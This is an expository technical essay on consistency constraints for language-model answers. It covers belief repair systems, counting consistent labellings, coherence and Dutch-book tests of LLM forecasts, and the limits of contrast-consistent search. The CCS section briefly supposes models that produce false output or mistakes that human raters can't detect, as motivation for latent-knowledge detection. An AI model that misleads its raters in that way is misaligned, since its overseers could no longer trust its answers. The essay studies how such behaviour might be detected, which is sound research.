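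*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the model Macaw answers that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but also that a sparrow doesn't have feet. Suppose its confidence in these answers is 0.9, 0.95 and 0.7, and that the penalty for reversing an answer rises with the confidence in it. Suppose also that breaking the rule connecting the answers carries a larger penalty than reversing any one of them. The repair with the smallest penalty is then to reverse the last answer and accept that a sparrow has feet. If the confidence in that answer were 0.97 instead, the repair with the smallest penalty would be to deny that a sparrow is a bird. Both repairs remove the contradiction by reversing one answer, so the choice between them depends only on the penalties.

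Which repair is smallest also depends on how we measure size. Suppose we must reverse either one answer with confidence 0.99 or two answers with confidence 0.6 each. BeliefBank adds the confidences, so reversing the single answer is the smaller repair, at 0.99 against 1.2. Mitchell and colleagues' system, ConCoRD, multiplies odds instead. The odds are 99 to 1 for the single answer and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 for the pair, so it would reverse the pair. If the confidences are accurate and the errors independent, multiplying the odds gives the most probable consistent labelling.

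Kassner and colleagues wrote 2,612 rules using existing databases of general knowledge. ConCoRD instead uses a second model that estimates whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Mitchell and colleagues tested both approaches with two sizes of Macaw on about 12,600 facts about animals and plants. They measured consistency as the share of applicable collected rules that the answers obey, and accuracy by F1, which suits this test because most of the correct answers are "no".

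| Answers | Smaller model: F1 | Smaller model: consistency | Larger model: F1 | Larger model: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.831 | 0.835 | 0.855 | 0.871 |
| Repaired with estimated relations | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.947 |
| Repaired with collected rules | 0.862 | 0.934 | 0.905 | 0.936 |

Both kinds of repair improved accuracy. For the smaller model, the collected rules gave the most consistent answers but improved accuracy much less than the other kind did. The model that estimates relations probably added some of its own knowledge about animals.

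The test is also somewhat biased towards repair. Kassner and colleagues labelled only some of the facts by hand and derived the rest by applying their rules, so most of the "correct" answers fit the rules by construction. The rules also have exceptions. For example, they assume that neighbouring categories in a hierarchy of nouns never overlap, but some do.

Consistency alone would not have produced these gains. Each collected rule starts from a positive claim, as in "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", so answering "no" to every question would break none of them. The weights prevent this by penalizing reversals of Macaw's confident answers. In ConCoRD, a number β between 0 and 1 sets the balance between keeping Macaw's answers and making them consistent. At β = 1 the system returns Macaw's answers unchanged, and at β = 0 it considers only consistency.

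In both systems, the researchers chose the weights using facts whose truth they already knew. Kassner and colleagues used 1,072 facts about seven animals and plants to find the rule weights that gave the highest F1, and Mitchell and colleagues used the same facts to choose β. Although neither system trains on correct answers in the usual sense, correct answers help decide which repair it selects.

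ConCoRD's designers also added a preference by hand. Suppose a belief entails ten statements and the system treats three of them as false. Calling the belief false satisfies all ten entailments. If the second model is 90% confident of each entailment, the original scoring favours "false" by 1,000 to 1, before taking Macaw's own confidence into account. Mitchell and colleagues thought this unreasonable when most of the entailed statements were true, since the exceptions might be mistakes. They changed the scoring to reward cases in which both the belief and the entailed statement are true. In the same example, the new scoring favours "true" by 100 to 1. They report that this change consistently improved performance.

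Repair tends to help when the original answers are more often right than wrong. Suppose a model answers three questions that must have the same answer, and we repair its answers by majority vote. If the model is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the vote is right 78% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35% of the time, so the repair makes the answers worse. If the model gets all three wrong for the same reason, there is no contradiction to repair.

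Macaw is far smaller than current models, so the size of these gains may not carry over to them. REFLEX, a 2023 successor by several of BeliefBank's designers, has the model generate the relevant statements and rules itself. They reported that repair raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing accuracy, but they did not claim the large accuracy gains of the earlier systems. *Internal coherence maximization*, a 2025 algorithm for labelling statements without being given the correct answers, also has a repair step, which uses the model's own predictions instead of tuned weights.

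## How many world-views survive a set of consistency constraints

Repairing a set of answers starts from the answers someone already has. Without them, every consistent world-view is a candidate, and the constraints determine how many there are. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n statements true or false, and for several common types of constraint we can count exactly how many of these satisfy the constraints.

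### Five kinds of constraint

Suppose the list consists of statements and their negations, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Exactly one member of each pair must be true, so each pair has two possible labellings instead of four. A list of n statements has n/2 pairs, so 2^(n/2) labellings survive.

Other constraints require two statements to have the same label or opposite labels. "Ben is older than Carla" and "Carla is younger than Ben", for example, must have the same label. When such links join several statements into a group, labelling one member fixes the rest. If there are c groups, counting an unlinked statement as a group of its own, 2^c labellings survive. (None survive if a loop of links requires some statement to have the opposite of its own label.)

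Links of this kind are the simplest *parity rules*, which say whether the number of true statements in some set is odd or even. A hallway light with three switches gives a larger example. If the light is on exactly when an odd number of switches are up, then an even number of the statements "switch 1 is up", "switch 2 is up", "switch 3 is up" and "the light is on" must be true. Changing any one of the four labels turns a labelling that obeys the rule into one that breaks it, and vice versa, so the rule eliminates exactly half of all labellings. Each further parity rule halves the survivors, unless it follows from the earlier rules or contradicts them. With n statements and r independent rules, 2^(n−r) labellings survive.

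A multiple-choice question with k possible answers, at most one of which is true, has k + 1 consistent labellings, one for each answer being true and one in which all are false. With m such questions, (k + 1)^m labellings survive. If exactly one answer to each question must be true, k^m survive.

Chains of implications are much more restrictive. In the series "The town has more than 1,000 inhabitants", "The town has more than 2,000 inhabitants", and so on, each statement entails all the earlier ones. A consistent labelling therefore has "true" up to some point and "false" after it, so n statements have n + 1 consistent labellings.

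| Constraints on 100 statements | Surviving labellings | Bits still open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 |
| 30 independent parity rules | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 70 |
| 25 questions, at most one of four answers true | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 58 |
| 50 negation pairs | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| A chain of implications | 101 | 6.7 |
| "Same" or "opposite" links that form 5 groups | 32 | 5 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of surviving world-views. This is how many bits of information, beyond the constraints, are needed to single out one of them.

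### Ranking ten films

Suppose someone wants to rank ten films from best to worst, without ties, and has one statement for each pair, such as "Film A is better than film B". There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, ways to label the statements true or false. The constraint is transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Three films give three pairwise comparisons, which can be labelled in eight ways. Two of these labellings are circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, or the reverse. The other six are the possible orders of the three films. Ten films have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, since any of the ten can come first, any of the remaining nine second, and so on. Transitivity therefore rules out all but one in 9.7 million labellings, but picking out one of the remaining orders still takes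 about 21.8 bits, compared with 45 bits for picking out one of the original labellings.

Treating the constraints as independent gives a wrong estimate of this number. Ten films contain 120 sets of three, and transitivity within each set rules out a quarter of the labellings. Multiplying 2⁴⁵ by (¾)¹²⁰ gives about 0.04, which would mean that no ranking is possible. The estimate is too low because the sets share comparisons, so a labelling that breaks the rule in one set usually breaks it in others too.

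### From survivors to checks

If all the survivors are equally probable, a yes-or-no check supplies a full bit of information only when it splits them into equal halves. Twenty-one comparisons therefore can't always identify the right ranking of ten films. Twenty-two can, if each is chosen in the light of the earlier results. If the comparisons are badly chosen, even 44 may not be enough, because someone who compares every pair except the fifth- and sixth-best films still has two possible rankings. Someone who starts with the right ranking can confirm it with nine checks, one for each pair of neighbours, because transitivity implies the rest. Fewer checks are needed in this case because the proposed ranking already contained information obtained in some other way.

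Constraints can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. Without any, 20 checks on 100 statements leave 80 undecided. If constraints link the statements into five groups, so that one label in a group fixes the rest, five checks are enough. But the links also spread mistakes. If the one check in a group of 20 is wrong, all 20 labels will be wrong without contradicting one another.

### Why constraints can't choose between mirror images

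Some survivors are mirror images of one another, and the constraints then give no reason to prefer either. Let C be a list of constraints, and let σ be a reversible transformation, such as giving every statement the opposite label or exchanging two statements. We can apply σ to a labelling A, and we can also apply it to the constraints by rewriting them in the changed terms. The argument has three steps:

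1. If A satisfies C, then σ(A) satisfies σ(C), because making the same change to the labelling and the constraints doesn't affect whether they fit.
2. Suppose that σ leaves the constraints as they were, so that σ(C) = C.
3. Then σ(A) satisfies C.

This is a standard result in computer science. *Symmetries of Symmetry Breaking Constraints* (2010) uses the first step to prove that changing a problem in this way never affects whether it has a solution, and *Symmetry Breaking for Maximum Satisfiability* (2008) includes the conclusion in its definition of a symmetry.

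Reversing every label in a consistent world-view leaves it consistent under negation pairs, "same" and "opposite" links, transitivity, and parity rules that cover an even number of statements. If the correct world-view satisfies these constraints, so does the one that is wrong about everything. For example, a transitive ranking of films from best to worst is still transitive when reversed. The surviving world-views therefore come in opposite pairs, so their average accuracy is exactly 50%, however few survive.

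Reversing the true and false labels breaks the constraint for multiple-choice questions with three or more answers, because it makes several answers true. But exchanging two answers to the same question leaves the constraint unchanged. For the chain of population statements, we have to reverse both the labels and the order of the statements. With 100 thresholds, this turns a town that passes 30 of them into one that passes 70.

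The proof shows that any scoring method that uses only the constraints gives A and its mirror image σ(A) the same score, because σ maps everything the method uses to itself. This includes methods that choose the survivor that agrees most with the others. The proof is needed because such a method might otherwise favor one mirror image over the other, even though both obey all the constraints and are in that sense equally good.

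A transformation can turn survivors into survivors without leaving the constraints unchanged. Suppose the constraints are "p is true" and "p or q is true". Then p must be true and q can be either, so swapping true and false for q turns survivors into survivors. But the swap also changes the second constraint to "p is true or q is false". *Static Symmetry Breaking in Many-Sorted Finite Model Finding* (2020) distinguishes symmetries of the constraints from symmetries of the solutions, and notes that the solutions can have more. Looking only for transformations that leave the written constraints unchanged may miss some of the alternatives.

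Programmers often want to get rid of symmetric solutions, because searching through them wastes time. Walsh (2020), in *On the Complexity of Breaking Symmetry*, gives the example of a delivery problem in which several trucks have the same capacity and start from the same depot. Exchanging two trucks makes no difference to the deliveries. A common remedy is to add constraints that keep only one solution from each class of symmetric ones, usually the one that comes first in a kind of alphabetical order. A different order keeps different solutions. Walsh proves that the method is impractical in general, because for any reasonably simple order there are symmetries that make it NP-hard to tell whether a solution comes first in its class. (No one knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem.)

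When a programmer keeps only one of several symmetric solutions, the choice matters for truth labels, though not for trucks, because one labelling may be right and its mirror image wrong. Suppose the symmetry reverses every label and the programmer keeps the solution that comes first alphabetically. Since "false" comes before "true", this amounts to declaring that the first statement on the list is false.

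### Random clauses

Real sets of constraints usually mix several types, and there may be no simple formula for the number of survivors. Mathematicians have studied a standard model of such mixtures. A *clause* requires at least one of k claims to be true, where each claim is a statement or its negation. "If p and q, then r", for instance, means the same as "not-p, or not-q, or r". Of the 2ᵏ ways to label the k statements, the clause forbids only one. If we choose clauses at random, any particular labelling therefore has a probability of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of obeying the first one, and (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵐ of obeying m of them. Adding this up over all the labellings gives the expected number of survivors:

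2ⁿ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵐ.

A clause with three claims removes about 0.19 bits on average. After 200 such clauses constraining 100 statements, the expected number of surviving world-views is still about 3 × 10¹⁸.

The average number of solutions can be very misleading. With 1,000 statements and 4,500 three-part clauses, it is about 10⁴⁰. But Achlioptas and Moore, in *Random k-SAT*, describe experiments from the early 1990s in which almost every set with fewer than 4.1 such clauses per statement had a solution and almost every set with more than 4.3 had none. The average is so high because a few sets have enormous numbers of solutions.

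The formula is more accurate for longer clauses. For clauses of length k, it implies that solutions almost certainly disappear once there are 2ᵏ ln 2 clauses per statement, which is about 710 when k = 10. Achlioptas and Moore proved that solutions persist up to at least about half that ratio, and *The Threshold for Random k-SAT is 2^k ln2* then reduced the gap between the two bounds to an amount that grows only in proportion to k. Even near the upper limit, a set that has any solutions may have many. *Faster Random k-CNF Satisfiability* (2019) shows that their number can be large and still be an exponentially small fraction of all labellings.

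Unlike purely random clauses, the constraints in a real problem may all be true of the actual world, in which case the correct world-view survives however many constraints there are. Similar world-views can survive too. Suppose there are 420 random three-part clauses about 100 statements, and the correct labelling satisfies them all. A labelling that is wrong about exactly one statement breaks a clause only if the clause mentions that statement and its other two parts are false. The probability that a clause mentions the statement is 3 in 100, and given that it does, the probability that its other parts are false is 1 in 7. The labelling therefore has about a 16% chance of satisfying all 420 clauses. On average, about 16 of the 100 statements could each be relabelled, with the others left unchanged, without causing a contradiction, even though 4.2 clauses per statement is about as many as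 a random set can have before it usually contradicts itself.

### Counting when there is no formula

A computer can quickly count the survivors for negation pairs, linked groups and parity rules, but nobody knows a fast way to count them exactly for clauses in general. *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) calls this the canonical #P-complete problem, which places it among the hardest problems of counting solutions. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy, as when each clause has only two claims.

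We can estimate the number, however, by adding random parity rules. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) explains that each rule keeps roughly half of the solutions. If adding 20 rules usually leaves a solution and adding 22 usually leaves none, there were probably about 2²¹, or two million, to begin with. Each random rule acts as a made-up bit of evidence, so the number of rules needed to eliminate the survivors is roughly the number of bits of real evidence that are missing.

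In *Probabilistic Model Counting with Short XORs*, Achlioptas and Theodoropoulos (2017) trace the idea to Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani. In the original version, each rule involves on average half of all the statements, which makes the search for solutions very slow. Achlioptas and Theodoropoulos proved that much shorter rules still give reliable estimates, especially when there are many solutions.

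### Coherent probabilities as mixtures

People often have a degree of confidence in a statement instead of labelling it true or false. A *credence* is the probability that someone gives to a statement, and a set of credences is *coherent* if it is consistent with the laws of probability and the constraints. Bruno de Finetti showed that the coherent credences are exactly the mixtures of the surviving labellings. A mixture gives each surviving labelling a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and each statement's credence is the weighted average of its values in those labellings, counting true as 1 and false as 0.

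"There will be heavy rain tomorrow" entails "There will be some rain tomorrow", so only three of the four ways to label the two statements true or false are consistent.

| Labelling | Heavy rain | Some rain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Light rain | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Dry | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mixture | 0.6 | 0.9 | |

Credences of 0.6 in heavy rain and 0.9 in some rain are therefore coherent. Credences of 0.95 and 0.55 are not, because no survivor has a higher number in the first column than in the second, so no average of survivors can. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives a short general proof. Any probability distribution gives each survivor a weight, which is the probability that its labels are all correct, and the credence in a statement is the total weight of the survivors that make it true. Conversely,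 any set of weights defines a probability distribution.

Predd and colleagues also prove that incoherence has a cost in accuracy. A common penalty for forecasts, the Brier score, squares the difference between each credence and the outcome. Here are the total penalties for three forecasts about the rain:

| What happens | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.17 | 0.205 | 0.125 |
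| Light rain | 0.37 | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| Dry | 1.17 | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The incoherent forecast in the middle does worse than either of the others whatever happens. Every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that is sure to get a lower penalty, while no coherent forecast has such an alternative. This theorem holds for a wide class of penalties besides the Brier score. But a coherent forecast can still get a higher penalty than an incoherent one. Someone who gives heavy rain a credence of 0.01 and some rain 0.02 is coherent, but gets a penalty of 1.94 if there is heavy rain, more than nine times the penalty of the incoherent forecaster.

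The symmetry result also holds for credences. If reversing every label leaves the constraints unchanged, then replacing every credence x in a coherent set with 1 − x gives another coherent set. A forecaster who is 90% confident of every truth is therefore as coherent as one who is 90% confident of every falsehood. Only the set that gives every statement 50% is unchanged by this replacement.

### Measuring incoherence with bets

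De Finetti expressed coherence in terms of betting. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, at odds that a person considers fair, that guarantees the person a loss. The forecaster who gave 0.95 to heavy rain and 0.55 to some rain should be willing to pay $0.95 for a ticket worth $1 if there is heavy rain, and to sell for $0.55 a ticket worth $1 if there is any rain. After both deals the forecaster is $0.40 poorer and can't recover the money, because the ticket the forecaster bought pays only if the ticket the forecaster sold does too. De Finetti proved that credences are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them.

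Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this theorem to evaluate and train language models, because applying it doesn't require knowing the right answers. The "if and only if" also makes the test complete, so if a model's answers pass, no further test of those answers can show them to be incoherent. But they may fit many different sets of beliefs, and Andrews warns that the beliefs could still be terrible. Similarly, a theorem by Sydney Afriat says when a consumer's choices could come from someone pursuing a consistent goal, but usually many different goals would explain them equally well.

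We can measure how incoherent a forecast is only if we limit the stakes, because anyone with a Dutch book can make the profit as large as they like by multiplying all the bets. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests language-model agents, records only whether their probabilities are incoherent. If the stakes can't add up to more than $1, the largest guaranteed profit becomes a useful measure. In the rain example, it is $0.20. It is also the smallest amount by which we must be willing to change each credence to make the set coherent, which in this case means moving both 0.95 and 0.55 to 0.75.

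Forecasts can also be incoherent over time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a procedure whose present forecast differs from the average of the forecasts it expects to make after learning more. If D is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event, a series of bets can take up to D/(1 + D) of the initial wealth with certainty, or about 9% when D is 0.1. This result also concerns only internal consistency, and either forecast may be accurate.

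### Incoherent forecasts from language models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the capped measure to 15 language models. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next trading day. Dividing the possible returns into four ranges gives 14 events, such as "the return falls in the lowest range" or "the return falls in one of the two middle ranges". Of the 16,384 ways to label 14 statements true or false, only four are consistent, one for each range. A coherent set of 14 probabilities is therefore a mixture of these four labellings, and three numbers determine it.

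The models usually answered each question in a separate session, as they would if different users had asked. In one case, a model gave the two middle ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave 0.8167 to the return falling in either one. The first two add up to 0.7833, so a bettor could guarantee a profit at the model's odds by betting on each range and against the return falling in either. If each winning bet pays a third of a dollar, the profit is about $0.011.

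Across 100 combinations of a stock and a date, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for their more detailed experiments partly because it had looked especially coherent in earlier trials, so its results may not be typical.

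The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the models' average Brier scores fell in a narrow range, from 0.197 to 0.216, probably in part because daily stock returns are so hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who ignored the history and always gave each of the four ranges its usual frequency as a probability would score about 0.205 on average. Some models' accuracy scores may also be too good, because their training data may have included the dates being forecast.

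The correlation doesn't show that making a model's forecasts coherent would make them much more accurate. If the guaranteed profit against a forecast is d, Predd and colleagues' argument implies that coherence alone guarantees an improvement in the average Brier score of at most d². That limit is 0.04 when d is 0.2, but only 0.000004 when d is 0.002. Checking the probabilities against one another therefore misses nearly all of the error in the most coherent models' forecasts.

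More closely connected questions exposed more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks and then added questions about both together, the guaranteed profit, which measures incoherence, rose by 0.0024. This is partly because adding events can never lower the measure, but incoherence also rose when they kept the number of questions fixed and chose more closely connected ones.

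Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, increasing incoherence by up to about tenfold. One of the remarks that increased it most was a user's note that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Incoherence also increased when a user mentioned having drunk coffee that morning. Chance variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

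The same method works for events that nobody can check yet. For the stock's return on a single day ten years after the original date, the average guaranteed profit was 0.0077, nearly four times the average for the next day.

When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions in a single prompt, its incoherence fell almost to the level of rounding errors. To achieve that, a model only needs to choose any four probabilities that sum to 1 for the four ranges and add them up correctly. It doesn't need to know anything about the stock.

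## Contrast-consistent search and why its loss accepts any labelling

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, applies a consistency requirement to the numbers a language model computes while it processes a statement, instead of to its answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to find out what a model has learned about a question even when its output is false. They worried that models trained to imitate people would repeat human mistakes, and that models trained to please human raters would make mistakes the raters can't detect.

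CCS is an unsupervised method, meaning that it produces labels without being given any correct ones. Burns and colleagues thought this could work because truth follows rules that few other features inside a model are likely to follow. They used the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

### How the method works

1. Turn each yes/no question into a *contrast pair* of texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and x⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". One is true and the other false.
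2. Run the language model on each text and record its *activations*, the list of numbers that one of its layers produces at the end of the text.
3. Normalise the activations. Subtract from each "Yes" text the average over all the "Yes" texts, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the most obvious difference within every pair would be the last word.
4. Train a probe that takes the normalised activations φ(x) and outputs p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b). Here θ is a list of weights, b is a single number, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The output is supposed to be the probability that the text is true.
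5. To answer a question, average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

Training adjusts θ and b to reduce a *loss*, which for each question is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that gives 0.5 to every text would satisfy it. The second term is zero when at least one of the probabilities is 0, which is true of a probe that gives 0 to every text. The sum is zero only if one text gets 1 and the other gets 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

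Burns and colleagues trained each probe from ten random starting points and kept the result with the lowest loss. They tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, using about nine differently worded prompts per dataset.

| Method | Average accuracy | Typical variation between prompts (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% | 6.9 |
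| The model's own answers, adjusted so that half go each way | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| A probe trained on correct answers | 83.7% | 2.4 |

The averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Over half of the four-point gain over the adjusted answers came from T5, for which CCS was right 71.5% of the time and the adjusted answers 58.8%. For RoBERTa, CCS did about two points worse than the adjusted answers. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, which is stronger evidence that CCS had found something general.

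Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting prompts with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models were little affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS therefore seems able to find the truth when a model's output is false, though the strange format may have caused the drop rather than the falsehoods, since a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect. They did not test CCS on models that lie on purpose.

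### A labelling and its reverse

The loss doesn't determine which of a probe's two answers means "true". If we change the sign of b and of every weight in θ, each output p becomes 1 − p, and the probe gives the opposite answer to every question. The first term of the loss doesn't change, and neither does the second if the two probabilities in each pair add up to 1. The same symmetry keeps a fully reversed world-view consistent across pairs of a statement and its negation.

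Burns and colleagues therefore scored each test set both ways and reported the higher accuracy. This takes one bit per test set from the correct answers, and it prevents any method from scoring below 50%. Flipping a coin for each of 400 test questions would score about 52% on average. The effect on the reported figures is small, but without the correct answers a user wouldn't know whether a probe that separates the statements well is right 85% or 15% of the time.

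They also described a way to choose which group is the true one without using correct answers, though they did not use it in their evaluations. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Salmon are mammals" in the other. If the grouping follows truth, exactly one of these statements is true, so "Cats are mammals and salmon are mammals" must be false. Whichever group the probe puts this sentence in is therefore the false one.

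This works if the probe already tracks truth or its exact reverse. It doesn't help in general, because any labels for the basic statements can be extended consistently to their combinations. Someone who thinks salmon are mammals and cats are not will also think the combined sentence is false. A probe that tracked this person's opinions would group the combined sentence with "Cats are mammals", and we would conclude that cats are not mammals.

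### Theorem 1: every yes/no feature has a perfect probe

In 2023, a group mostly at Google DeepMind proved that the problem goes far beyond the reverse labelling. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q. It need not have anything to do with the answer. Their first theorem is that the probe with

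p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

has the lowest possible loss, and that its answers are h.

With these values, the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The second term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, one of which is always 0, so it is also 0. Both terms are squares, so the loss can't be lower than zero. The averaged prediction is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

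Consider four questions:

- Are cats mammals? (Yes)
- Does 22 + 59 equal 237? (No)
- Is Paris in France? (Yes)
- Are salmon mammals? (No)

Let h be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise. The corresponding probe answers yes, no, no and yes, so it is wrong about Paris and salmon. Its loss is zero, the same as for a probe that answers every question correctly. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer the four questions, and each has a probe with zero loss.

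### Theorem 2: any probe can be turned into one for any labelling

A real probe never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so its loss is never exactly zero. Even among such imperfect probes, the loss gives the truth no advantage. Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem shows that for any probe p and any labelling g of the questions, there is a probe p′ that has exactly the same loss as p and gives the answers in g.

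They first corrected a quirk in the loss. The original second term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so a probe that had to give every text the same number would do best with 0.4. They replaced it with

min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²,

which treats 0.4 and 0.6 alike.

The function p′ has the same outputs as p wherever p already gives the answer in g. Wherever p gives the other answer, p′ replaces p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) with 1 − p(x⁻). In the proof, a and c stand for p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) on one question where the outputs change.

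1. The first term of the loss was (a + c − 1)². It becomes ((1 − a) + (1 − c) − 1)² = (1 − a − c)², which is the same number.
2. The second term was the square of the smallest of a, c, 1 − a and 1 − c. The change turns these into 1 − a, 1 − c, a and c. They are the same four numbers, so the smallest is the same.
3. The averaged prediction was ½(a + 1 − c). It becomes ½(1 − a + c), which is 1 minus the old value, so the answer is reversed.

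The loss on each question is therefore unchanged, and all the answers now match g. The exception is an average of exactly 0.5, because 1 − 0.5 is also 0.5. The original loss has the same defect, since exchanging a and c reverses the answer but leaves both terms of the loss unchanged.

The next table applies the theorem to an imperfect probe that gets all four questions right. The target is again the "mentions an animal" labelling.

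| Question | p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Answer | p′(x⁺), p′(x⁻) | Answer | Loss for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes | 0.02 |
| Does 22 + 59 equal 237? | 0.1, 0.9 | No | 0.1, 0.9 | No | 0.01 |
| Is Paris in France? | 0.8, 0.1 | Yes | 0.2, 0.9 | No | 0.02 |
| Are salmon mammals? | 0.3, 0.8 | No | 0.7, 0.2 | Yes | 0.05 |

Both probes have an average loss of 0.025, although one is right every time and the other half the time.

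### Which probe training finds

The theorems are about all functions from texts to probabilities, but CCS uses linear probes, which can't produce all of them. This hardly matters for the four questions. A layer's activations typically contain a thousand numbers or more, so with only eight texts there is usually a linear probe for every labelling except "yes to everything" and "no to everything". A probe answers "yes" when it scores the "Yes" text higher than the "No" text. Normalisation makes the average score of both groups equal to b, so neither text can score higher for every question.

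With thousands of questions, a linear probe can match only labellings that correspond to some pattern in the activations, but these include every feature that the model represents in a suitable form. Which one training finds depends on the probe's inductive bias, which can come from the prompt, the training procedure, the starting weights or the choice of model. Farquhar and colleagues write that there is no robust argument that any of these favours knowledge. They expect training to find the most *salient* feature, meaning the one most prominent in the activations. That feature could be truth, and in Burns and colleagues' tests it often seems to have been something close to truth.

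Normalisation can also make truth less prominent. Suppose that being true adds t to a text's activations along some direction and being false subtracts t. If half the correct answers are "yes", the "Yes" texts average zero along this direction, and normalisation changes nothing. If 90% of the correct answers are "yes", they average 0.8t. Subtracting this average leaves the true "Yes" texts at 0.2t and the false ones at −1.8t, which reduces the variance along the direction to 36% of its original value. Another feature is then more likely to stand out.

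*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues trained only on sets with equally many "yes" and "no" answers, and reports that CCS and similar methods can do worse without this balance. Balancing a dataset this way requires knowing the correct answers, so the original tests used more information about the truth than the description of the method suggests.

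### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran five experiments to see what CCS finds in practice. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of T5, one of which (T5-FLAN-XXL) had been further trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and *k-means*, which sorts data into clusters. They applied both to the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair. They ran each method 50 times from different random starting points.

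In the first experiment, Chinchilla processed film reviews followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word for both texts in a pair. All the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the words were added. PCA and k-means now mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed", and many CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

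A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts in a pair the same probability, so its loss would be high. To get a low loss, the probe has to give a high probability to "positive. Banana" and "negative. Shed" and a low one to the other two combinations. No weighted sum of a "positive" feature and a separate "Banana" feature can do this. PCA also needs a feature for the combination, because any effect that "Banana" has on both texts equally disappears when we subtract one text's activations from the other's. So the activations probably already contained a direction for the combination of the two words. This suggests that a model's activations can contain many features that an unsupervised method might pick, besides the ones people would think to list.

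The effect depended on the dataset and the model. On a dataset of topic questions, Chinchilla's activations varied more with the correct answer than with the added word, so PCA and k-means still did well. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, though some CCS probes on it still detected the added words.

The second experiment used a more realistic distraction than the words "Banana" and "Shed". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, then gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

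Farquhar and colleagues note in a footnote that their results fit two readings equally well. The prompt includes "Alice thinks it is positive" and ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so the probe could be tracking Alice's opinion or checking whether the two words match. A prompt in which Alice expressed her opinion without using either word would help to separate these readings. On both, the probe has learned something other than the sentiment of the review, so the main result doesn't depend on which reading is correct.

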